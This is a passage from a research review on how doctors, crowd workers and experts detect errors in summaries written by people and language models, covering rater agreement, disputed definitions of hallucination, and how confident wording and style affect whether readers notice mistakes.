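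These specialists judged accuracy separately from style. They gave both sets of summaries an average of 4.7 for writing style, but rated the surgeon's higher for the description of the accident (5.6 compared with 4.7) and the timing of events (5.5 compared with 4.8). By contrast, the crowd workers in *SummEval* gave almost the same scores on every scale. Some of ChatGPT's errors may have come from the transcription, because the software converted the Swiss German consultations to standard German.

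An analysis of the poorly rated ChatGPT summaries found invented information in 7 of 60 evaluations. Three specialists rated each summary, so this could mean three to seven faulty summaries. The surgeon who had written the human summaries did this analysis. Camathias and colleagues say he did not know which summaries were ChatGPT's, but he could presumably recognize his own.

### Whether raters could tell who wrote a summary

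Most of these studies hid the author's identity so that raters' opinions of AI would not affect their scores. This only works if raters can't guess who the author is. When Lozano and colleagues asked the headache specialists which of the four summaries a human expert had written, 32 of 50 answers (64%) were right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In the 18 wrong answers, the specialists chose Sonnet's summary 9 times, GPT-4o's 7 times and Llama's twice.

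The specialists mostly relied on signs other than factual errors, often mentioning how focused and complete a summary was and how good its references were. They mentioned signs of clinical judgement in seven of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. Some raters took typing errors as evidence of a human author, and others noticed that some summaries were wrongly presented as systematic reviews.

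The specialists could recognize a colleague's work, but this did not give specialist-written summaries a clear advantage on correctness. Those summaries scored 9.14 out of 10, and Sonnet's scored 9.12. GPT-4o's score of 8.16 was significantly lower, but Llama's 8.56 was not.

The GPs were much better at guessing. When they saw a GP's summary and GPT-4's summary of the same record, they identified the author correctly in 89.8% of 420 ratings, compared with about 50% expected by chance. All seven were also co-authors of the study. Shemtob and colleagues acknowledge that this could have favoured the human summaries, which scored slightly higher on average for overall quality (7.39 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's).

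The errors the GPs reported show no sign of such a bias. They noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in those written by GPs. They used the word "hallucination" only once, for the invented reason in the diabetes record. However, these counts come from the raters' comments, and nobody rechecked the summaries for errors the raters had missed.

### How far specialists agree

Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, measured agreement in a much larger group. They asked 31 clinicians in and around Ghent, Belgium, to judge the same 30 summaries of real hospital discharge letters, which doctors had altered to protect patients' privacy. GPT-4o wrote all the summaries, so there was no human authorship to conceal from the clinicians. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 questions about layout and 33 about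 content. When they judged content to be wrong, they also said whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated.

The table compares this study with the other four in which practising doctors rated summaries. The intraclass correlation (ICC), an agreement statistic for numerical ratings, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things rated.

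| Study | Raters | Summaries | Author hidden | Agreement | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lozano and colleagues | 10 headache specialists | 40, with five raters each | Yes, but 64% guessed correctly | Main results give averages only | 0.86 points lost for correctness by specialists, 0.88 by Sonnet |
| Deschepper and colleagues | 31 clinicians | 30, all by GPT-4o | Does not apply | Median Cohen's kappa of 0.36 | Hallucination in 3.1% of content answers |
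| Shemtob and colleagues | 7 GPs | 140, with three raters each | Yes, but 89.8% guessed correctly | Raters differed by 1.4 points out of 10 on GPT-4's summaries and 2.0 on GPs' | 11 inaccuracies by GPT-4, 12 by GPs |
| Gao and colleagues | 15 cardiac surgeons | 10 | No | ICC of 0.77 for correctness | 35 low scores out of 150, of which 26 were probably false alarms |
| Camathias and colleagues | 3 orthopaedic specialists | 40 | Yes | ICC of 0.64 for overall impression | Invented information in 7 of 60 evaluations of ChatGPT |

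The Ghent clinicians judged the content correct in 77.5% of their answers. Missing information was the most common fault, at 15.6%. The medication section had the most hallucinations, at 7.8%, although some of these were inferences that other clinicians accepted, such as calling a vitamin "unchanged".

Two clinicians often disagreed about whether something was a hallucination. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.235 for this category. The clinicians chose it in 3.1% of answers, so the probability that a second clinician would also choose it after a first had done so is:

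0.031 + 0.235 × (1 − 0.031) ≈ 0.26

If one clinician marked a hallucination, another clinician answering the same question about the same summary would mark it only about one time in four, so neither could serve as a reliable standard for the other.

Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for "temporary medication", a term the clinicians interpreted in different ways. Many of them also marked errors in the wrong format, even after receiving a manual and a demonstration, and Deschepper and colleagues could not use the clinicians' written explanations. The clinicians still needed training in the task, despite their medical knowledge. GPs and hospital specialists gave similar overall ratings.

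The same study also reports an ICC of 0.945, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the contrast with kappa partly to the layout questions, which nearly everyone answered "yes". The number of raters probably matters more. The average of many ratings is more reliable than a single rating because individual differences partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

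k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 31 raters and a reliability of 0.36 each, this comes to 0.946, almost exactly the reported figure. For the content questions alone, Fleiss' kappa for whether an item was correct was 0.240, which gives 0.907, and the reported ICC is 0.908. The high ICC therefore most likely describes the average verdict of all 31 clinicians, and it doesn't mean that any two of them would give the same answers.

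Gao and colleagues report an ICC of 0.77 for the average correctness score of all 15 surgeons. Working backwards from that figure gives a reliability of only about 0.18 for a single surgeon's score. This estimate is rough because there were only ten cases and the margin of error on the 0.77 runs from 0.52 to 0.93. Still, a dataset that relies on one surgeon's scores would be far less reliable than 0.77 suggests.

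Averaging ratings also doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. Of the five scales, the surgeons agreed most on correctness, which was also the one affected by the suspected date errors. If several surgeons marked down the same summary for the same wrong reason, the ICC would rise.

### How long close checking takes

Careful checking by people with medical training is slow. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two raters mark every unsupported, contradicted or incorrect fact in 200 summaries for patients, half written by doctors and half by language models. The raters, whom the paper calls "medical experts", were sixth-year medical students who had passed their second state examination and were working in a hospital. Both also co-wrote the paper.

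The students practised on twelve examples, then worked separately and settled their differences by discussion. Each student spent 70 hours on the 200 summaries, or 21 minutes per summary, even though the researchers had chosen sources of no more than 4,000 characters (roughly 650 words). At that pace, one rater would need 560 hours to check the 1,600 news summaries in *SummEval*.

Even this much work could establish only whether a statement appeared in the chosen source, a single section of the patient's record. The doctors who wrote the summaries may have used information from elsewhere or known things nobody had written down, so Hegselmann and colleagues say the "hallucinations" in doctors' summaries should usually not count as errors. A more experienced doctor checking the summaries against the same section would have faced the same limit.

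The cost also keeps samples small. Hegselmann and colleagues used the marked errors to test whether cleaner training data makes a model more faithful. Llama 2 averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on the doctors' original summaries, and 1.55 after training on versions without the marked hallucinations. But each average comes from only 20 summaries, and the number of hallucinations varied widely among them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

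Other studies report similar or longer times. The headache specialists spent more than 120 hours on their 200 assessments, an average of more than 36 minutes each. The orthopaedic specialists had to listen to a consultation of about 15 minutes before rating a pair of summaries. The GPs took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a record before summarizing it, and a rater would have to read the same record to check a summary thoroughly. The radiologists were faster, at about two to three minutes per report, but they had no separate source to search.

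Each Ghent clinician had to answer 96 questions on each of 30 summaries, or 2,880 in total, which may be more than busy doctors have time for. Deschepper and colleagues could not measure how long this took because the clinicians were free to take breaks. One clinician agreed much less with the others, and the researchers think delays in starting and finishing the work may have been part of the reason.

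### The missing lay raters

None of the five studies in the table asked lay people to judge the same summaries, so they can't measure how much expertise adds. The GPs, for example, reported 23 inaccuracies in 140 summaries. Lay readers with the same records might have found fewer because they didn't understand the medical terms, or more because they couldn't rely on what seemed medically plausible.

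The closest comparisons are between people who all have some relevant training. Residents know less radiology than their seniors but are still doctors. In Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbot answers, the initial raters without a medical background were AI researchers.

Adding a lay group to the five studies would not be enough to show what medical knowledge contributes, because the studies have no independent list of the errors in their summaries. Without one, researchers can count the errors that doctors reported but not the ones that doctors missed. The radiology study has such a list because the researchers planted the errors themselves. If people without medical training had read the same 100 reports, with the same instructions and time, their results could have shown which errors take medical knowledge to find. Lay readers might do as well as residents on mismatched units, for instance,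 but much worse on findings left out of the impression.

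## Disagreement over what counts as an error

The radiology report with the bone fragment in the wrong hand clearly contains a mistake, but errors in ordinary summaries are often less obvious. Two raters can notice the same phrase, compare it with the same passage and still disagree about whether it is an error, because they have different standards for what a summary may say.

### Three hard cases

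Raters may disagree about a summary that adds a true fact missing from the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the source "President Biden visited Japan today" and the summary "Joe Biden was in Japan today." The source doesn't give Biden's first name, so a strict rater would mark the summary as unfaithful, although most readers would see nothing wrong with it.

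Raters may also disagree about whether a reasonable inference is an error. In another *FaithBench* example, the source says that 23% of students at the University of Mississippi are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. The summary says the university has "a diverse student body". Bao and colleagues treat this as a hallucination, though a harmless one, because the source does not assess diversity. Under the definition in *LONGEVAL*, a rater could accept the statement as heavily implied by the source.

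*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" when a summary fills in something the speakers left unsaid. Such inferences are common in conversation, because people don't say what the other person already knows. Suppose a woman texts a friend that she is at gate 14 and boards in ten minutes, and the summary reads "She is at the airport." She probably is, but she could be at a ferry terminal.

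The third case is a statement that misleads even though the source fully supports it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examined summaries made only of sentences copied from the source, and one of its five types of problem is giving a wrong impression by selecting biased information. Suppose an article says that a drug halved the number of migraines and that a third of the patients stopped taking it because of side effects. A summary that copies only the first statement would pass a check of each claim against the source. One rater might call it inaccurate and another accurate but incomplete.

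Some researchers give borderline cases their own labels. Ding and colleagues labelled the sentence about the green jacket and the Masters "Out-Dependent", meaning that a rater can verify it only with outside knowledge. They used "Ambiguous" for sentences whose verdict depends on how the rater interprets them. A substantial proportion of their 2,044 sentences were Out-Dependent. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for ambiguities that would make a summary sentence hard to check. The final labels have a kappa of about 0.73, but this was measured after two experts had reviewed the linguists' answers and made the final decision on every sentence.

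### Borderline labels in *FaithBench*

Bao and colleagues designed their labels to cover disputed cases. Their dataset contains 660 summaries of 66 passages, with each passage summarised by ten different language models. They chose passages for which automatic checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Most of the 11 raters were experts in hallucination detection, and half had published research on it at leading conferences. The raters marked every phrase that was or might be a hallucination and gave it one of three labels.

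| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, so the verdict may depend on the rater | A train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but one that readers would accept or welcome | "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden" |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | "Penguins cannot fly" becomes "No birds can fly" |

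Whether a rater labels an unsupported addition benign or unwanted depends on what the rater knows. One source names the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film. The summary calls it a film, and the raters labelled this benign. Another source says that by 22 February 2020 there were 77,984 confirmed cases, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary says they were cases of a "disease", and the raters labelled this unwanted because the source doesn't say so. Most readers would recognize Covid-19 from the date and places. The addition is true, and the study defines an unsupported addition as unwanted only if it isn't factual, so "benign" would have been the better label.

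At least two raters judged each summary, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements. They could keep their original verdict if they were confident in it. Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0 in the first round. Bao and colleagues attribute this to how easily even experienced people miss hallucinations. Discussion raised alpha considerably. For the final figures, each rater's label for a summary was the worst one they had given any phrase in it. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels alone. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third group.

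Inattention probably does not explain that drop, because the raters had already pointed out to each other what they had seen. But part of the drop is built into the labels, since a rater who chooses "questionable" is in effect predicting that someone else would disagree. Alpha also depends on the number of categories and how often raters use each one, so the three figures are not strictly comparable.

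The standard also affects how models compare. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one hallucination for four of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 66% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Flash if only unwanted hallucinations count as errors, but much worse if all three kinds do. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo also swap first place, but this means little because each model's percentages are based on 61 summaries and the two are never more than three summaries apart. The passages were also unusually difficult, so the table doesn't show how often these models make errors on ordinary text.

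Before the main study, the raters tried out the labels on 30 summaries. Many of the sports summaries required knowledge of European sports terms, which the raters didn't have. Their experience with hallucinations didn't help them understand these terms, though an ordinary fan of the sport might have known them. Some source passages also contradicted themselves, and no summary can be faithful to both sides of a contradiction. Bao and colleagues inspected all the passages and removed the problematic ones, so the agreement figures cover only texts these raters could understand. Agreement would probably have been lower with the sports passages left in.

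### Unstated diagnoses in doctors' telephone calls

Raters can also judge a statement to be a hallucination without thinking it wrong. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studied calls in which a doctor asks a cardiologist at a larger hospital to accept a patient with a suspected severe heart attack. Software transcribed 31 calls, and GPT-4o summarized them. Seven resident physicians listened to the recordings and scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with two residents for each summary. They scored accuracy and freedom from hallucination separately, and a hallucination meant any information that a rater could not verify in the recording.

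For several patients, GPT-4o stated whether their circulation was stable, although nobody on the call had done so. It inferred this from their vital signs or from descriptions of them as pale or sweating. The residents correctly applied the study's definition in labelling these inferences as hallucinations, but did not report them as inaccurate.

The evidence for this comes mainly from the residents' written comments. The average scores for accuracy (4.6) and freedom from hallucination (4.4) differed little given how much individual ratings varied. Agreement was also low as measured by weighted kappa, which averaged 0.19, partly because three-quarters of all scores were 5. The two residents gave exactly the same score 62% of the time.

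The residents may have disagreed partly because some applied the definition more strictly than others. One resident gave the lower average score for four of the five summaries with the worst agreement, and often commented on unstated inferences, missing information and wrong timing. The others may have been too lenient. All seven knew that a model had written the summaries and knew what the study was meant to show.

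More dangerously, GPT-4o several times recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. With a single hallucination score, this counts the same as a sensible inference about a pale patient. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrications and valid inferences separately.

One of the inferences shows how medical knowledge can affect a rater's judgement. The doctors on the call said that a patient had an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, a liver disease. The summary added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. A lay rater who couldn't find the term in the recording might assume that GPT-4o had made it up. A doctor would know that the diagnosis fits both facts and could confirm that adding it was reasonable.

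But the same knowledge could lead a doctor to accept the diagnosis as if the call had supported it. Nobody on the call made that diagnosis, and confusion in a patient with cirrhosis can also come from an infection or low blood sugar. The residents noticed that the diagnosis was missing from the call, but we can't tell from their comments how many similar inferences they accepted because the conclusion seemed obvious. Qi and colleagues found that when language models were used as judges, their own knowledge also biased their verdicts, particularly on additions that were true but not in the source.

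### Whether people or models write more accurate summaries

Two papers disagree about whether people or language models write more accurate summaries. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared GPT-4's summaries with human-written ones on five tasks, with 50 texts for each. Raters marked 151 sentences in the human summaries as containing hallucinations, and 43 in GPT-4's.

Pu and colleagues also report what share of these were extrinsic (additions to the source) rather than intrinsic (conflicts with the source). The table lists the two types separately, with the intrinsic counts calculated from the reported percentages.

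| Task | Human, all | Human, intrinsic only | GPT-4, all | GPT-4, intrinsic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 13 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Several news articles | 62 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| News summarized in another language | 15 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Computer code | 46 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 151 | 44 | 43 | 26 |

When additions from outside the source are not counted, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 108 sentences to 18, and 14 of those 18 come from the task with several news articles. For computer code, the human summaries go from having five times as many hallucinations as GPT-4's to having one fewer. The people who wrote these summaries were probably not trying to stay within the source. A programmer who describes a piece of code may know what it is for, even if that isn't stated in the code. Pu and colleagues do not report how many of the additions were true,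 so it is impossible to tell from the counts how many were useful background and how many were invented.

One example given of an error in a human-written summary is open to dispute. An article about a death at a Disney parking structure called it the second such incident "in the last several months", and the summary said "three months". The summary's writer may have guessed the number or known it from earlier reports.

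*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reached the opposite conclusion with five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers rated the human summaries more faithful than those of every model, but preferred some of the models' summaries for coherence. The paper argues that judging summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, because they more often add background on purpose, while models more often make things up.

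To test the effect of the standard, the researchers ran four automatic checkers twice, once with only the source as evidence and once with web pages as well. The effect was clearest on SciNews, a dataset that pairs research papers with news reports for general readers. A reporter may explain what a gene does, for example, even if the paper doesn't. With only the paper as evidence, the human-written reports scored 0.689 out of 1, while the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. When the checkers could also use web pages, the human score rose to about the level seen on the other datasets.

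This suggests that much of the added background was true. The evidence is not conclusive, because a web search for a claim in a published news report may find the report itself, which would appear to confirm the claim. The crowd workers, who had the papers in front of them, did not penalize the human reports as the source-only check did. On a subset of 24 papers, they rated the human reports 0.37 points higher for faithfulness than the models' average, on a five-point scale. They may have accepted the background as legitimate, or not noticed that it was missing from the papers.

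Checkers can count more correct claims as errors when they see only part of what the writer used. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had a panel of five language models check summaries of cancer research against only each paper's title and abstract. The panel classed 40.6% of the claims in human-written summaries for lay readers as hallucinations, compared with 9.6% in model-written scientific summaries. Stenzl and colleagues think the human writers had added context to help their readers. Those writers had presumably also read the full papers, so a correct result from the body of a paper could count as a hallucination too. The two sets of summaries covered different papers and had different audiences, so we can't tell from these rates whether people or models are more accurate.

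A source-only standard doesn't fully explain why the two "Summarization is..." papers disagree. On four of the five datasets in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the human summaries scored higher than the models' even when the checkers used only the source. On one of these, DiverseSumm, which consists of sets of news articles about the same event, the human summaries scored 0.816 and the models' averaged 0.751. On a similar task, Pu and colleagues found 62 hallucinations in human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's. The papers used different models, human summaries and methods of checking, and any of these could have contributed to the different results. To find out which did, researchers would need to have the same raters judge both sets of summaries under both standards.

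## Experiments on how style changes the perception of errors

Good writing may have hidden an error from the crowd workers in *SummEval*, but the summaries they scored differed in too many other ways to be sure. Other researchers have changed the style of machine-written text and measured what raters noticed.

### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, gave five language models three kinds of task: summarizing a news article, writing a product description from a specification, and answering a "how to" question. Each model did the tasks once without a style instruction and once with each of four. The four instructions were to sound cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic"; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use short, simple words, as if for a child; and to use long words and technical terms.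 Raters saw the request and the output but not the style instruction.

The models produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd workers from Prolific scored each output for overall quality, a second group marked which types of error, if any, it contained, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although simple outputs also tended to seem less assertive.

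Two types of error matter most for summaries. A factual error was a statement that is false in the world, and raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. An inconsistency was a misrepresentation of something in the request. A request for a summary includes the article, so an inconsistency is close to unfaithfulness. The three researchers labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% under the cautious instruction.

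| Version | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every version, and the gap was widest for the assertive outputs. The researchers found more factual errors in the assertive outputs than in the cautious ones, while the crowd workers marked fewer in the assertive outputs. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

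The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers' sample was small. Their percentages correspond to 14 factual errors in 57 assertive outputs, 12 in 59 outputs with no special instruction, and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The gap between the crowd's and the researchers' error rates was about 6 percentage points wider for assertive text than for text with no special instruction, but three fewer errors in the assertive sample would have removed most of that difference. The contrast between assertive and cautious text is larger and so more convincing. The table gives only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the crowd and the researchers marked the same errors. If some of the crowd's marks were false alarms, the crowd missed even more errors than the rates suggest.

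Complex language had no such effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors at rates that did not differ significantly between simple and complex text. The researchers found slightly fewer errors in the complex outputs (11 of 59, compared with 15 of 60 simple ones), so the gap between their rate and the crowd workers' was narrower for complex text. If technical terms intimidated raters, we would expect a wider gap. Complex language did seem to hide repetition, which the crowd workers marked in 3.2% of complex outputs and the researchers in 15.2%. Assertive text showed a similar gap, 1.2% compared with 10.5%. The difficulty of fact-checking can't explain these misses, because a rater needs no outside facts to see that a text repeats itself.

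The hidden instructions changed the content of the outputs as well as their tone, so raters were not judging the same claims in two different tones. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin.

Only one of the three tasks was summarization, and the published error rates combine all three. The researchers used their own judgement as the standard of truth, and they acknowledge that it was not strictly unbiased. The models, which included Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, are old, and newer ones may make fewer errors or write in a different tone.

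### How one bad impression spreads

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether raters can judge one quality of a text independently of the others. Raters judged 900 outputs, from four models and human writers, in pairs. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced one output with text that the same model had written for a different request. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant and doesn't match the article shown to raters, but its statements are no less likely to be true.

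Raters gave the misplaced output a lower score than its partner more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it as less relevant and less consistent with the request. But they also reported factual errors and self-contradictions in it more often, although neither depends on the request. Their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse.

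The instructions covered almost exactly this case. Correct but irrelevant information was still supposed to pass for factual accuracy and contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an impression of the whole response and then expect errors if that impression is bad. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

Some of the extra factual errors may instead come from a mismatch between the source and the output. If a rater sees the specification of a kettle beside a description of a lamp, "has five brightness settings" can look like a false statement about the kettle. This explanation is harder to apply to self-contradiction, which concerns only the output.

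Fabbri and colleagues suspected a similar effect among the workers in *SummEval*. One remedy is to collect each rating in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that this makes the ratings less alike but costs more. The correlation between ratings also varies between tasks. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.69 between ratings of fluency and of preserved meaning in machine translation, but correlations below 0.5 for most pairs of qualities in the datasets it examined. A high correlation doesn't prove that one rating influenced the other, since a good system may do well on both qualities.

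Factual errors also had little influence on the overall scores. Hosking and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict an output's overall score from which of ten types of error were marked in it. The model gives each type a weight, which estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. A system could therefore earn good overall scores while making many false statements.

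This could mean that raters cared little about false statements or didn't notice them. The overall scores and the error marks came from different people, and the crowd workers in the later experiment appear to have missed most factual errors. If the marks are unreliable, the model will underestimate how much the errors matter to people who see them. Agreement on factual errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.64, the lowest for any type, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

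Raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, which were more closely related to nearly every type of error than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list of error types. Asking raters to look for errors first can therefore change which qualities they score highly.

Raters' preferences matter because developers train models on scores like these. In the experiment with hidden instructions, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Llama 2, which had been trained extensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive, because the models also differed in other ways.

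### Planted errors and confident wording

Researchers who plant errors in a text don't have to rely on their own ability to find them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions. The answers were correct, contained minor or major factual errors, or had spelling or grammar mistakes, and each kind was written at about 100 and about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked every answer and edited those that didn't have the intended flaws. Some of the major errors were absurd, such as advice to manage stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

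Crowd workers and a group of "experts" chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well educated but not specialists in the subjects. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A difference of *d* points between two versions implies that the higher-rated one should win this share of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win:

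expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Crowd workers rated long correct answers 1091 and long answers with major factual errors 1025, which implies that they would prefer the correct version only 59% of the time. Experts rated them 1162 and 892, which implies that they would prefer the correct version 83% of the time. Crowd workers also rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones (1025 to 970), while experts rated the short correct answers higher (1029 to 892).

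A preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because the instructions asked raters to consider the level of detail, among other qualities. But length also affected the separate ratings for accuracy. Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy rating by 93 points, while adding several minor factual errors to a long answer lowered its rating by only 20. They rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally, at 963 and 955.

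Wu and Aji say that their judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers with grammatical ones, but the difference was only 10 points in the crowd workers' overall ratings of long answers. The experts strongly preferred correct but ungrammatical answers, which scored 1108, compared with 892 for answers with factual errors. The experts' ratings are less precise because they come from 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

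In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of confident wording by keeping the answer the same. They showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be right. Different people saw the same answer with low, medium or high confidence and with a long explanation, a short one or none. The versions without an explanation differed only in whether they included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

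People believed the answers more when they were worded confidently or had longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two.

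Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers, so it made sense for them to look for clues in the wording. Such clues can help, since people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's calculated confidence. A rater with the source text should need these clues less, but one who doesn't check it is in much the same position as these participants.

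A confident tone is often a poor clue to accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o to express its confidence when answering exam-style questions in five languages. About 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It was only slightly more accurate when it sounded confident than when it didn't.

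Rathi and colleagues then had bilingual people read hard geography questions with the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so English results may not carry over to raters working in other languages. The experiment measured whether people trusted an answer, not whether they noticed a particular error. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements more than on strongly worded ones. Summaries usually consist of plain statements, so people may trust them even when they don't sound especially confident.

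A label can also change how people judge a text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, found that judgements on most qualities were more favourable when the same text was labelled "human-authored". Coherence was a partial exception, since one text drew more criticism for coherence whichever label it carried. The experiment did not test accuracy, but a label may also have contributed to the cardiac surgeons' false alarms about dates.

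### Why readers miss wrong details

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people who use language models, 58% of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognized them mainly by poor content quality. That clue doesn't help readers notice one wrong name in an otherwise good summary. Participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) were overconfident in their wrong judgements, so people can't count on feeling doubtful when they are wrong either.

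Ease of reading may partly explain why style changes how people perceive errors. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or harder to read against a white background. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the others. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Reber and Schwarz suggest that people take the ease of processing a statement as a sign that it is true. For statements that people had seen before, a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found an effect of 0.49.

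The review *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other features that affect ease of processing, including fonts, handwriting and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Hosking and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that well-written prose works in the same way. If ease made errors harder to notice, their crowd workers should have marked fewer factual errors in simple language than in complex language, but they did not. An assertive tone may work differently, by suggesting that the writer knows the subject.

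People can also learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood rather than truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to do this more easily with colour contrast than with repeated statements. Training might therefore make raters rely less on how smoothly a summary reads, though the experiment didn't involve summaries.

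People can also miss an error because the wrong detail fits its context too well. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the story is about Noah. Across four such questions, people who had the relevant knowledge still overlooked the error 52% of the time. In a second experiment, people verified statements, which is closer to a rater's task, and overlooked 26.5% of the errors. The effect disappeared when the question named Nixon, who has nothing to do with the Bible.

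Some errors in summaries follow the same pattern. The summary that described Conor McGregor as defending José Aldo's belt named the wrong fighter, but both men were in the match. If it had named a golfer, almost everyone would have noticed the error. An invented detail that fits the setting should be similarly hard to notice.

Psychologists disagree about what happens in people's minds when they miss an error. The traditional view is that they don't sense anything wrong, and only deliberate thought can correct their first answer. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) argues instead that correct and incorrect intuitions compete from the start. If so, a rater who misses an error may still have had a slight sense that something was wrong.

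*Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people caught more of these errors when errors were more common. Raters who find a mistake in every second summary may therefore stay more alert than those who find one in every fifty. Human checking could become less reliable as models make fewer errors. For the same reason, studies with many planted errors, such as the one in which half of the radiology reports contained mistakes, may overstate the share of errors people catch in routine work.

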